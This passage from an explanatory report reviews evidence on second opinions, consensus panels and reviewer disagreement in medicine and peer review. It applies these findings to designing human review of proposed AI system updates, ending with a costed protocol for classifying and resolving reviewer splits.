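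The largest trial is Sweden's MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. In the AI group, a system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

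AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers and standard double reading caught 73.8%, with the same rate of false positives. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The plausible range for this difference runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but it did not establish a reduction. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* treats the difference as a real reduction.

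In MASAI, the single radiologist had the AI's marks and risk score, so most women still got two opinions, one of them from software. The trial therefore does not show that one reader is enough, but it does suggest that a programme can safely reserve its second human reader for the riskiest cases if it can identify them well. Screening programmes can check their method of identifying these cases against thousands of confirmed cancers. Few organisations have a comparable record of harmful updates, and for novel ones there may be no past cases.

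### Biopsies sent to a specialist centre

When a patient moves to a specialist centre and its pathologists re-examine the original tissue, they create a record of a second opinion. For *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* (Ronchi, Pagliuca and colleagues, 2021), two specialists at a melanoma unit in Naples reviewed 121 moles and melanomas that other laboratories had diagnosed.

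| Result of the review | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 53 | 44% |
| Minor change with no effect on treatment | 27 | 22% |
| Same diagnosis, but a different stage | 11 | 9% |
| Different type of diagnosis | 30 | 25% |

The review changed the patient's treatment in 33 cases (27%). The specialists concluded that ten patients diagnosed with melanoma had a harmless mole and that five diagnosed with a harmless mole had melanoma. In another 13 cases the first pathologist could not decide, and the specialists called eight melanoma and five benign.

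These rates would be far too high for ordinary biopsies. Dermatologists had considered all 121 growths suspicious enough to remove. They sent patients to the unit either because the first pathologist had diagnosed melanoma or because they doubted a more reassuring report and still suspected melanoma. Most cases (79%) also came from laboratories that diagnose fewer than 100 melanomas a year. The review changed the type of diagnosis in 28% of the cases from these laboratories and in 12% of those from larger ones, although there were only 26 cases in the latter group.

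The specialists also had more evidence than the first pathologists. They cut new sections from the tissue, ordered special stains and, in the hardest cases, ran genetic tests. This extra evidence may have contributed as much to their success as the second reading did. An organisation that sends disputed updates to a senior reviewer could expect both to contribute there too. If the senior reviewer overturns a quarter of the disputed updates, that doesn't mean a quarter of all the organisation's approvals are wrong. Giving the first reviewer the same extra tests might also provide some of the benefit with fewer resources.

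Ronchi and colleagues conclude that the second opinion improves patients' care. But they treated the specialists' diagnosis as correct and did not follow the patients to check whose diagnosis was right. The two specialists independently agreed on 95% of cases, though they worked in the same unit and could have made the same mistakes.

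## How consensus panels decide and whether they agree with each other

The two specialists in Naples usually agreed with each other, but specialists at another melanoma unit might have reached different diagnoses. Any panel produces one answer, and its records do not show whether an equally qualified panel would have given the same one. Whether two panels agree depends on the kind of case and on how the members combine their judgments.

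### Four procedures

In an independent vote, the members judge each case separately and the majority answer stands. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three physicians labelled each patient's illness without seeing one another's labels, to guard against group pressure and dominant personalities. The researchers used any label that at least two physicians had chosen.

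In arbitration by a senior reader, two people judge each case separately, and a more experienced colleague settles the cases on which they differ. This means a single reviewer decides all the hardest cases. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, a 2025 study, a senior eye specialist settled such disagreements every week.

In open discussion, the members talk until they agree or give up. Some panels collect separate judgments first, and others start talking straight away.

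The Delphi method keeps judgments private for longer. Each member answers alone, a coordinator reports the group's answers back, usually anonymously, and the members revise their own. This usually takes several rounds. Modified versions often add a meeting. The three experts who set the reference diagnoses for the Breast Pathology Study used a modified Delphi method with four full-day meetings.

Published studies often leave the procedure unclear. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies in which a panel supplied the final diagnosis. They counted 17 combinations of methods for first assessing a case, reaching a decision and handling disagreement. Panels decided in a meeting about three times as often as they combined separate judgments. Only 29 studies explained how the panel handled disagreements,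 and 83% left out information needed to repeat the process. Bertens and colleagues often could not tell whether "consensus diagnosis" meant that people had talked until they agreed or only that more than one person had taken part. Another group has since drafted reporting standards for such panels, *The LEADING guideline* (2025).

### How divided panels are before they talk

The breast experts gave the same diagnosis on 180 of the 240 slides (75%) before any discussion. Elmore and colleagues report that 650 of the experts' 720 individual initial diagnoses matched the diagnosis they later agreed on. The match rate was 97% for DCIS and invasive cancer but 80% for atypia, which the participating pathologists also found hardest to diagnose.

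These figures can be used to estimate how much the meetings changed. The unanimous slides account for 540 of the 650 matches, which leaves 110 for the 60 disputed slides. If two experts had outvoted the third every time, the disputed slides would have produced 120 matches. The meetings must therefore have overturned a majority, or settled a three-way split, on between five and ten slides. On the other 50 or more disputed slides, a majority vote would have given the same answer with much less effort.

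A larger panel has more chances for dissent. In *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments* (2024), seven panellists independently judged whether each of 247 children had bacterial pneumonia, and they were unanimous on only 73 (30%). The researchers also measured agreement between the panellists' majority view and the panel's eventual consensus at three stages. κ was 0.30 when panellists knew only the child's history and examination results, 0.76 once they had also seen a blood test and chest X-ray, and 0.93 when they also knew how the child had fared afterwards. The panellists had not yet conferred at any of these stages, so most of the movement towards the consensus came from better information.

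### What discussion corrected in eye photographs

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting and discussion as ways of grading the same cases. The team, mostly at Google, was building a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed.

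The agreed grade differed from the majority grade on 113 photographs, or 6%. In 97 of those, the discussion made the grade more severe. On 22 photographs, most of the specialists had at first seen no disease, but all three later agreed that there was moderate disease. Of the 210 photographs with an agreed grade of moderate or worse, each specialist had initially caught between 74% and 82%, and a majority of them had caught 88%.

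A majority vote loses findings like these when only one of three specialists notices a faint sign. In a discussion, that specialist can point it out to the others. Adding more votes did not have the same effect. When Krause and colleagues pooled the specialists' votes with those of three general ophthalmologists, the majority missed 32 of the 210 photographs, compared with 25 for the specialists' votes alone.

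A specialist reviewed 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the agreed grade, to find out what had caused the differences. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel (36%). Other causes were confusion between real signs and artifacts such as dust on the lens (20%) and disagreement over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed (16%). These percentages reflect the specialists' greater expertise as well as their discussion.

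The specialists discovered they had been using different rules. Some had been treating fatty deposits as grounds for referral when they were up to twice as far from the centre of the retina as the protocol specified. A vote would have settled the grade for each photograph but left the different rules in place. They also agreed on more precise boundaries between grades, which resolved many of their other disagreements.

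Nobody checked the agreed grades against a further test or the patients' later eyesight, so the discussion may have introduced undetected errors. The specialists' scores also look better than they should, because the specialists helped set the standard they were scored against.

The choice of standard affected how good the models looked. The table shows how well three versions separated photographs with moderate or worse disease from the rest (AUROC):

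| Model | Scored against the majority grade | Scored against the agreed grade |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Sharper images raised the AUROC for detecting even mild disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the agreed grades, but seemed to help only slightly when measured against the majority grades. Sharper images make tiny lesions visible, and the majority had often missed those lesions, so a model that found them would have been marked wrong. A team that relied on majority votes might therefore have kept the blurrier images.

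Krause and colleagues conclude that grades agreed through discussion also produced a better model. They used these grades for only 3,737 photographs, 0.22% of the total, to choose settings such as image resolution, and trained the model on ordinary grades for the other 1.7 million. But the final model also had more training data and a newer design. The team did not build a version using majority grades to choose the settings, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the discussions.

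### Do two panels give the same answer?

*Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) tested whether panels agree with each other by having five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. The other four worked remotely, passing each disputed photograph round until everyone agreed. Agreement between the remote panels and the in-person panel was very high, with κ from 0.92 to 0.96. Two of the remote panels also used a form that listed individual signs of disease, and they reached agreement in fewer rounds.

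That κ gives credit for near misses. On a five-step scale, a difference of one step costs a sixteenth as much as a difference of four, so the panels could have differed by one step fairly often. Still, panels seem able to agree closely when the signs are visible and the scale is well defined. Other panels have not done as well:

| What the panels judged | Panels | Cases | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of retinopathy | 5 | 499 | 0.92–0.96 |
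| Cause of an ear complaint | 2 | 20 | 0.55 |
| Type of lung disease | 7 | 70 | 0.50 |
| Treatment for lung cancer | 11 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Whether to accept a research paper | 2 | 882 | 0.34 |

*Multicentre evaluation of multidisciplinary team meeting agreement on diagnosis* (Walsh, Wells and colleagues, 2016) compared seven lung disease teams from seven countries, each with at least one clinician, radiologist and pathologist. Their agreement on how likely a diagnosis was varied widely with the disease. Weighted κ was 0.71 for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, and 0.29 for hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an allergic inflammation. The researchers say doctors urgently need standard guidelines for hypersensitivity pneumonitis.

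Meeting as a team also made the specialists more confident. The teams were highly confident in 77% of their diagnoses of pulmonary fibrosis, compared with about 65% for clinicians and radiologists working alone. Some of that confidence may have been justified, since most teams' diagnoses predicted survival slightly better than their own clinicians' diagnoses did. However, that difference could be due to chance.

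In *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues (2020) gave 11 Dutch hospital boards the same scans and notes for ten lung cancer patients. For one patient, six boards recommended drugs or radiation before surgery and five recommended going straight to surgery. The researchers chose difficult cases, so boards presumably agree more often on ordinary ones. *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC*, a 2026 review, likewise finds that boards differ most on intermediate cases, where the evidence supports more than one reasonable treatment.

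Two panels can also agree perfectly on one question about a set of documents and hardly at all on another. In *The quality of communication about older patients*, two panels rated 25 letters referring patients to hospital. Their agreement (κ) was 1.00 on how well the letters described the patients' medication and 0.11 on how well they described the symptoms.

When two panels disagree, how each reached its decision can help determine which diagnosis to use. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, the source of the ear figures, researchers preferred a diagnosis that a panel's members had reached separately over one that had needed discussion, and a consensus diagnosis over a two-to-one vote. If neither rule applied, they recorded the case as indeterminate.

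Lung cancer boards at four Danish university hospitals disagreed on 16 of 60 invented cases. *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions* (Gouliaev, Szejniuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a later national meeting at which 52 specialists, seated in five regional groups, reconsidered 15 of the hardest cases. The groups agreed on the stage of the cancer in ten cases, on the treatment in five, and on everything in three.

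The researchers credit the joint meeting with reducing disagreement, but other changes may have contributed. The same specialists presented the scans to every group, which removed one source of disagreement. The researchers had also picked the cases with the most disagreement, so some would probably have produced more agreement on a second attempt anyway. In three cases, the groups could not agree on whether to aim for a cure because the notes left out how fit the patient was, which they could not have learned from more discussion.

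### Two committees for the same papers

The largest comparison of panels comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe sending each paper in a random 10% of the 2021 submissions to two separate committees. Nearly every committee had at least three reviewers, plus an area chair who led the discussion and recommended a decision. Neither committee knew about the other.

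The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that chose at random, with the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. The organisers had run a smaller version of the experiment in 2014 with similar results, so the conference's rapid growth did not seem to have made its decisions less consistent.

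The 23% is probably too low because 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews were counted as agreement. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

Discussion seems to have done little to bring the committees closer. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 after the first reviews and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had talked. If each committee had three reviewers who differed independently, the first figure implies a correlation of about 0.31 between two individual reviewers, so averaging three scores would have raised the correlation far more than discussion did.

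Even unanimous committees sometimes disagreed with each other. On 24 papers, every member of one committee wanted to accept and every member of the other wanted to reject. A unanimous decision by a panel at a gate would look decisive in the log, even though another panel might unanimously decide the opposite.

The organisers later showed the chairs of split papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the replies, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. On some papers, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. These disagreements are the easiest to fix, because the committee that missed the problem only needs to be told about it.

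Conference committees fill a limited number of places and judge how interesting each paper is, whereas an update only has to be good enough to be approved. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had scored their paper higher, which may have pushed the two committees' decisions further apart.

A smaller part of the experiment, in which reviewers could flag papers for a separate ethics review, is closer to a novel case because many reviewers were unsure what deserved a flag. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

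### Shared knowledge or social pressure

When panel members know different things, a discussion lets them share that information, while a vote does not. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* (Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues, 2019) found 15 studies in which doctors or medical students pooled their judgments on complex cases. In three, researchers gave team members different facts about the same patient. Only one of the 15 compared people working together with people working alone, so there is little direct evidence on which works better.

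The evidence from outside medical imaging is mostly discouraging. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers assessed hospital care. After they talked, agreement rose within pairs but not between them. Measuring agreement only within pairs would have made discussion appear to improve the reviewers' reliability.

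*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in three experiments with panels that award research grants, panels agreed with one another less after discussion than individual reviewers had before it. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes research on larger grant panels, in which discussion reduced disagreement among members but did not make the final score more reliable. Neither summary supports the idea that discussion leads different panels to the same answer.

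One possible reason is that members defer to rank. Rastogi and colleagues tested this at a 2022 AI conference by randomizing whether a paper's reviewers could see each other's names. For the 484 papers with both senior and junior reviewers, the final decisions were closer to the senior reviewers' scores when names were visible. The evidence is modest (p = 0.04, and the trial tested several other questions), and the trial did not measure whether senior reviewers were right more often. The trial may also understate the influence of rank, because the person who made the recommendation could see the names in both groups.

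Junior reviewers posted about the same number of comments whether or not names were visible. Senior reviewers posted fewer when their names were visible, so their greater influence did not come from posting more.

In hospital meetings, some professions contribute much less than others. In *Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management*, observers of one breast cancer team scored surgeons' contributions highest and specialist nurses' lowest. If the nurses knew something about a patient that the others didn't, the team may not have heard it.

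The evidence that early opinions sway a group is mixed. Stelmakh and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. For half of the papers in the trial, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and the least favourable to respond. For the other half, they reversed the order. If the first speaker had undue influence, the first group of papers should have had a higher acceptance rate. According to Rastogi and colleagues, the trial found no sign of this. All the reviewers had already written their own reviews and could read everyone else's, so the first speaker revealed little new.

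In another experiment that Rastogi and colleagues describe, reviewers who saw invented scores attributed to colleagues changed their own 47% of the time. They lowered 64% of their initially high scores but raised only 24% of their initially low ones. If reviewers of AI updates behaved the same way, discussion would make a panel more likely to reject an update.

Recording private judgments first does not prevent this influence, since the reviewers in that experiment had already given their own scores. But it lets an organisation see which decisions the discussion changed. The organisation can then check whether a member pointed out a fact that the others had missed, as the retina specialists did, or whether people simply moved towards a colleague's opinion. A missed fact is a good reason to change a decision about an update, but when people simply move towards a colleague's opinion, the panel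 appears to agree and a judgment that might have been useful is lost.

### Rules that call for more than one person

Few laws require several people to review the work of an AI system. The clearest example is Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so one refusal is enough to prevent action. EU or national law can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. "Separately" suggests independent checks, but the article does not explicitly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's conclusion.

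Under the Act, this requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of system to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original date still applies unless that change became law before August 2026.

When manufacturers use clinicians' readings as the reference standard for testing software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that they report the number of clinicians, their qualifications and their instructions. Manufacturers should also explain how they combined the readings and dealt with inconsistencies. The clinicians who set the standard should not also be readers in the test. The guidance is not legally binding and sets no minimum number of clinicians.

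Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but one person could approve a change to the software that produces the matches. The FDA's imaging guidance covers the evidence that a product works, and it affects an update only when the manufacturer has to test the changed version.

Another FDA guidance document covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes to an AI device in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The plan should explain how the manufacturer will set the reference standard for testing the changes, but the FDA does not require a panel to approve each update.

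## Ways to use disagreement as information

When a panel reaches one answer by vote or discussion, it usually keeps that answer and discards the reviewers' individual decisions. An organisation that keeps those decisions can learn to predict which cases will divide reviewers and send them to more people, train a system on the full range of answers, or look for the gap in its rules that led reviewers to decide differently. Which of these makes sense depends on why the reviewers disagreed, which a vote count doesn't show.

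### Predicting which cases will split

An organisation could avoid many second reviews if it knew in advance which cases its reviewers would disagree on. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to predict, from only a photograph of the retina, whether doctors would disagree about its grade for diabetic retinopathy. Disagreement was common, and on more than 20% of the photographs it affected whether the patient should see a specialist.

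The best model had an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The AUC doesn't directly show how many splits a gate would catch. Suppose two reviewers would split on 20 of 100 proposals, and the organisation can afford a second review for 30. Choosing the 30 at random would catch six of the splits. Choosing the 30 with the highest scores would catch about 12 if the model's AUC were 0.78, and about eight if it were 0.58. (These estimates assume that the scores of split and unsplit cases follow bell curves of equal width.)

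Raghu and colleagues got better results by training a model to predict disagreement itself than by training it to predict the doctors' grades. The grade-based method is the more obvious one, and it treats a spread-out prediction as a warning. Models trained that way reached 0.73, or 0.77 after improvements. The researchers also proved that this method tends to overestimate disagreement when doctors have information the model lacks. Suppose two photographs look alike, but one patient's notes lead every doctor to choose "mild" and the other's lead every doctor to choose "moderate". The doctors agree about both patients, but a model that sees only the photographs gives each grade a probability of 50%, which looks like an even split. A model trained on disagreement learns to predict none for photographs like these. This matters at a gate, because reviewers often know things about a proposal that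 are not in its text.

Another test used photographs that many specialists had graded and that three doctors had discussed until they agreed on a final grade. The best model ranked these photographs by how far it expected individual grades to fall from the agreed grade. Its ranking was about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades. The comparison favored the doctors, because their ranking used the agreed grade and the model's did not.

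Prediction worked much less well for chatbot answers. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians, using simple features such as reply length and how much the criterion relied on value judgments. The AUC was 0.58. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a long list of numbers, gave 0.485, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues' reward model, which predicted divided preferences between chatbot replies, came in between.

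Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement is easier to predict in structured tasks such as grading images. That is plausible, but the studies also used different methods. Raghu and colleagues trained their models on top of a large network that had already learned to grade retinal photographs, while the HealthBench analysis applied simple statistical models to general-purpose embeddings. The 0.58 shows that simple methods fail on these cases, but a more specialised model might do better.

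Using only two graders per case also limits how high the score could go. Suppose physicians would always agree on 55% of cases and were evenly divided on the other 45%. Two graders would then disagree on 22.5% of all cases, the rate in HealthBench. Even a model that identified exactly which cases were divided would have an AUC of only 0.85, because the two graders would agree by chance on half of those cases. If the disagreements came from careless marking, equally likely on every case, no model could score above 0.5. Most of the retinal photographs also had only a few grades each, so this limit can't explain the whole gap between the two studies.

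Some routing doesn't require a trained model. Physicians disagree more when a message leaves out important context, so a gate could check each proposal for missing facts and request them before anyone reviews it.

Novel cases are the hardest to route because a model trained on past splits may predict little disagreement over a proposal unlike any in its records. An organisation that relies on such a model should also send a random sample of proposals to two reviewers. The sample would show how many splits the model misses and provide new examples to train it on.

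### What soft labels and reviewer models keep

In the experiments described earlier, models trained on soft labels (the share of reviewers who gave each answer) usually reflected human disagreement better than models trained on majority labels. But a soft label doesn't record which reviewer gave which answer.

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, tested whether that information is useful. Fifty-four eye doctors graded about 126,500 retinal photographs, though most saw only a small part of the collection. Two doctors gave the same grade 55% of the time. The researchers first trained a network on the average of the doctors' grades for each photograph. They then trained a second network with 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded the most photographs and one for the rest combined. Each output learned to predict its doctor's or group's grade, and the network's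 final grade was the average of the 31 predictions.

On 3,547 new photographs, the network trained on average opinions differed from the agreed grade of three retina specialists 23.8% of the time. Predicting each doctor's opinion separately reduced this to 21.9%, and giving some doctors more weight than others reduced it to 20.6%. For the simpler question of whether to refer the patient, errors fell from 9.9% to 9.1%.

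To learn how much weight to give each doctor, the network combined the predicted opinions of doctors who had not graded a photograph, compared the result with the opinions of those who had, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. Under this method, a doctor who was right where most colleagues were wrong would tend to get a lower weight. That did little harm here, since the weighted network performed best when tested against the specialists' grades, but it could matter where a whole profession shares a mistake.

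Guan and colleagues used the doctors' identities to find one correct grade, while Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, use labelers' identities to let someone choose whose views should count. They argue that a designer who has to act on a disagreement needs to know how many people disagree, who they are, and why. They cite a classifier of toxic online comments whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers accounted for labels from people outside the majority.

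One system learns to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment. The designer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with certain backgrounds. The system repeatedly draws people who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines those ratings into a verdict. It also shows the jurors' predicted votes and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

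Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments. The researchers' system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the juries implied by the original dataset, and they changed 14% of the classifications. This is evidence that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new classifications were better, because the researchers started from the premise that people disagree about what counts as toxic.

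| Method | What it keeps | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The most common answer | How to break ties |
| Soft label | How many reviewers gave each answer | What share of approvals is enough to act |
| Separate reviewer models | Who gave each answer | How much weight each reviewer gets |
| Jury | Who gave each answer and which groups they belong to | Who sits on the jury and how to combine their votes |

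Reviewer models are less useful at a gate than these results might suggest. Guan and colleagues built separate models only for doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs, and few reviewers of AI updates will have made that many decisions. Predictions of a reviewer's opinion are also least reliable on novel cases, and the organisation could ask the reviewer about those instead.

None of these methods records why the reviewers disagreed. The minority may have misread the proposal, interpreted the rule differently or objected to it on principle.

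### Finding the gap in the rule

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to infer annotators' reasons from the labels themselves. They distinguish three sources of disagreement about whether AI output is safe, which a majority vote treats alike. Annotators may misunderstand the task or do it badly, which calls for better training and quality control. The written policy may be unclear and need rewriting. Or annotators may hold different values, which calls for a discussion of whose views the system should reflect.

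One method fits a short list of rules to each person's labels, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". Researchers applied it to 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated, and compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some people had marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the instructions covered only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot responded to a harmful remark by dodging it or asking a friendly follow-up question. The policy did not specify whether either response was acceptable, so these disagreements revealed two gaps in it.

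Differences between groups were harder to classify. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly, then moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that an unclear policy is often hard to distinguish from a conflict of values, since clarifying the policy means choosing a side.

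One proposal is to add each under-represented group's rules to the majority's, so that the system flags whatever any group considers harmful. Because the rules can only mark a reply as unsafe, adding them would always make the system stricter. This approach resembles the Dutch screening rule that lets either reader recall a patient, which finds more cancers but also produces more false alarms.

Asking reviewers which rules confuse them would miss some of the worst unclear rules. Two reviewers can each be certain what a rule means and still disagree, and neither would report a problem. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a distinction between one reader being unsure what a rule means and several readers applying it differently. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) points out that people can disagree even when labelling unambiguous sentences, if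 their instructions are imprecise or don't cover unusual cases.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement to find such rules and rewrite them. The researchers took 56 principles from the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude, which guides the model's behavior, and asked five AI models whether thousands of real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

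To rewrite the rules, the researchers prompted a single AI model to interpret each one in 12 ways, based on methods judges use to read statutes. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement among the 12 interpretations. They measured disagreement by entropy, which here is 0 when all the interpretations give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. The table shows averages over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

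| What the reply originally had to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and reputation | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of the 12 dissented in every conversation, the average would be 0.413. An average of 0.033 would correspond to a single dissenter in about one conversation in 12.

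Part of this improvement came from making the rules less demanding. The original torture rule requires replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revised one only forbids replies that "promote or condone" it. A pasta recipe clearly satisfies the revised rule, but readers could disagree about whether it satisfies the original. The rules on privacy and freedom of thought also changed from duties to prohibitions. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but an organisation that wanted its chatbot to speak out against torture would have lost that requirement.

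He et al. acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not match what its author intended. Their interpreters were also AI models, so the experiment doesn't show that human reviewers would agree more. The person responsible for a rule should therefore read any rewrite and try it on cases where the old wording mattered.

### Asking experts to explain disputed cases

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of involving experts in rewriting a codebook for maths tutoring. Two education researchers had spent six months writing the codebook, a set of definitions and examples for sorting tutors' remarks into 29 kinds of teaching move or none. He, Zhou and colleagues went back to its first version and had six language models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new remarks. They suspected a gap in the codebook wherever the models disagreed strongly.

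The same two experts then did three different tasks, and after each one an AI model produced a revised codebook. As a test, the six language models used each version to label 4,032 remarks on which the experts had already agreed.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Matched the experts |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| AI revises it alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts check and edit the AI's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
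| Experts answer the AI's questions about the rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label disputed remarks and explain why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | six months of weekly work | 57.8% |

Having experts check and edit the AI's drafts added almost nothing in this project, though that is what reviewers do at most review stages. The AI had drafted its revisions without knowing how the experts would settle a disputed remark, and the experts saw a finished text that they could accept, reject or change. Having the experts label the disputed remarks worked much better. They could not see the models' answers, so they had to make up their own minds, and the AI learned from their explanations where the boundary lay.

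The comparison with the six-month codebook is less fair than it looks. The experts spent the three hours on the three tasks after finishing those six months, so they were drawing on everything they had learned. They had written the final codebook for people, but the test measured how well language models could use it. They also left agreed labels unchanged when the codebook later changed, which could count against the final version where it differed from those labels. The labelling task always came last, so practice may have helped too. The result is promising for gates, but it comes from two experts on one project and needs repeating elsewhere.

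Using AI models to find disputed cases also has a weakness, because models tend to share errors. If a rule misled all six models in the same way, they would not disagree, and nobody would look at the rule.

### A protocol for 100 proposals

Suppose an organisation receives 100 proposed updates, and two reviewers would disagree on 20 of them. The table compares several ways of assigning reviewers, with a third reviewer settling any disagreement.

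| Who reviews | Reviews | Splits found |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for every proposal | 100 | 0 |
| A second reviewer for 30 chosen at random | 136 | 6 |
| A second reviewer for 30 chosen by a model with AUC 0.58 | about 138 | about 8 |
| A second reviewer for 30 chosen by a model with AUC 0.78 | about 142 | about 12 |
| Two for every proposal, a third for splits | 220 | 20 |
| Three for every proposal | 300 | about 30 |

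Three reviewers find more splits than two because the third sometimes disagrees with two who agree. When three reviewers split two to one, a randomly chosen pair of them disagrees two times in three, so 20 splits between pairs imply about 30 among groups of three. Always using three reviewers, instead of adding a third only to break ties, would take 80 more reviews and reveal about ten more splits, but it would change no decisions. Compared with a single reviewer, two reviewers and a tie-breaker would change about ten decisions, or one for every 12 extra reviews.

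A tie-breaker settles the 20 splits without finding out what caused them. To find out, the organisation could ask both reviewers to look at each split proposal again, still without seeing the other's decision, and write down a reason. Someone then compares the reasons. The purchasing agent that proposes to pay a supplier before delivery shows what the causes might look like:

| Cause of the split | Example | Response | What goes into training |
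|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | One reviewer misread the amount and corrects the decision on a second look | Correct the record | The corrected decision |
| Missing information | One reviewer assumed the supplier was reliable and the other did not | Find out, then ask both again | The case with the missing fact added, or nothing if nobody can find it |
| Unclear rule | The policy allows early payment "for good reason", and the reviewers read this differently | The policy's owner rewrites it, and both decide again | The new rule and the new decisions |
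| Conflict of values | One reviewer puts good relations with suppliers first and the other puts protecting cash first | Someone with authority over the policy decides and records the objection | Nothing until that decision, or both answers with the reviewers' names |

The order of the checks matters. If reviewers have the same facts, agree on what the rule means, and still reach opposite decisions after a second look, they probably disagree about what the organisation should want. Voting would hide that disagreement, and so would having someone without the authority to settle it rewrite the rule again.

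Suppose that eight of the 20 splits are slips, five come from missing information, four from unclear rules and three from conflicts of values. The second look takes 40 reviews. Deciding again takes ten more reviews for the cases with missing information and eight for those with unclear rules, and the conflicts need three decisions from someone senior. This brings the total to 261 reviews, more than with a tie-breaker but fewer than with three reviewers for everything. The total leaves out the time spent finding facts and rewriting rules. These proportions are invented, and no study has measured the real ones for overseen updates.

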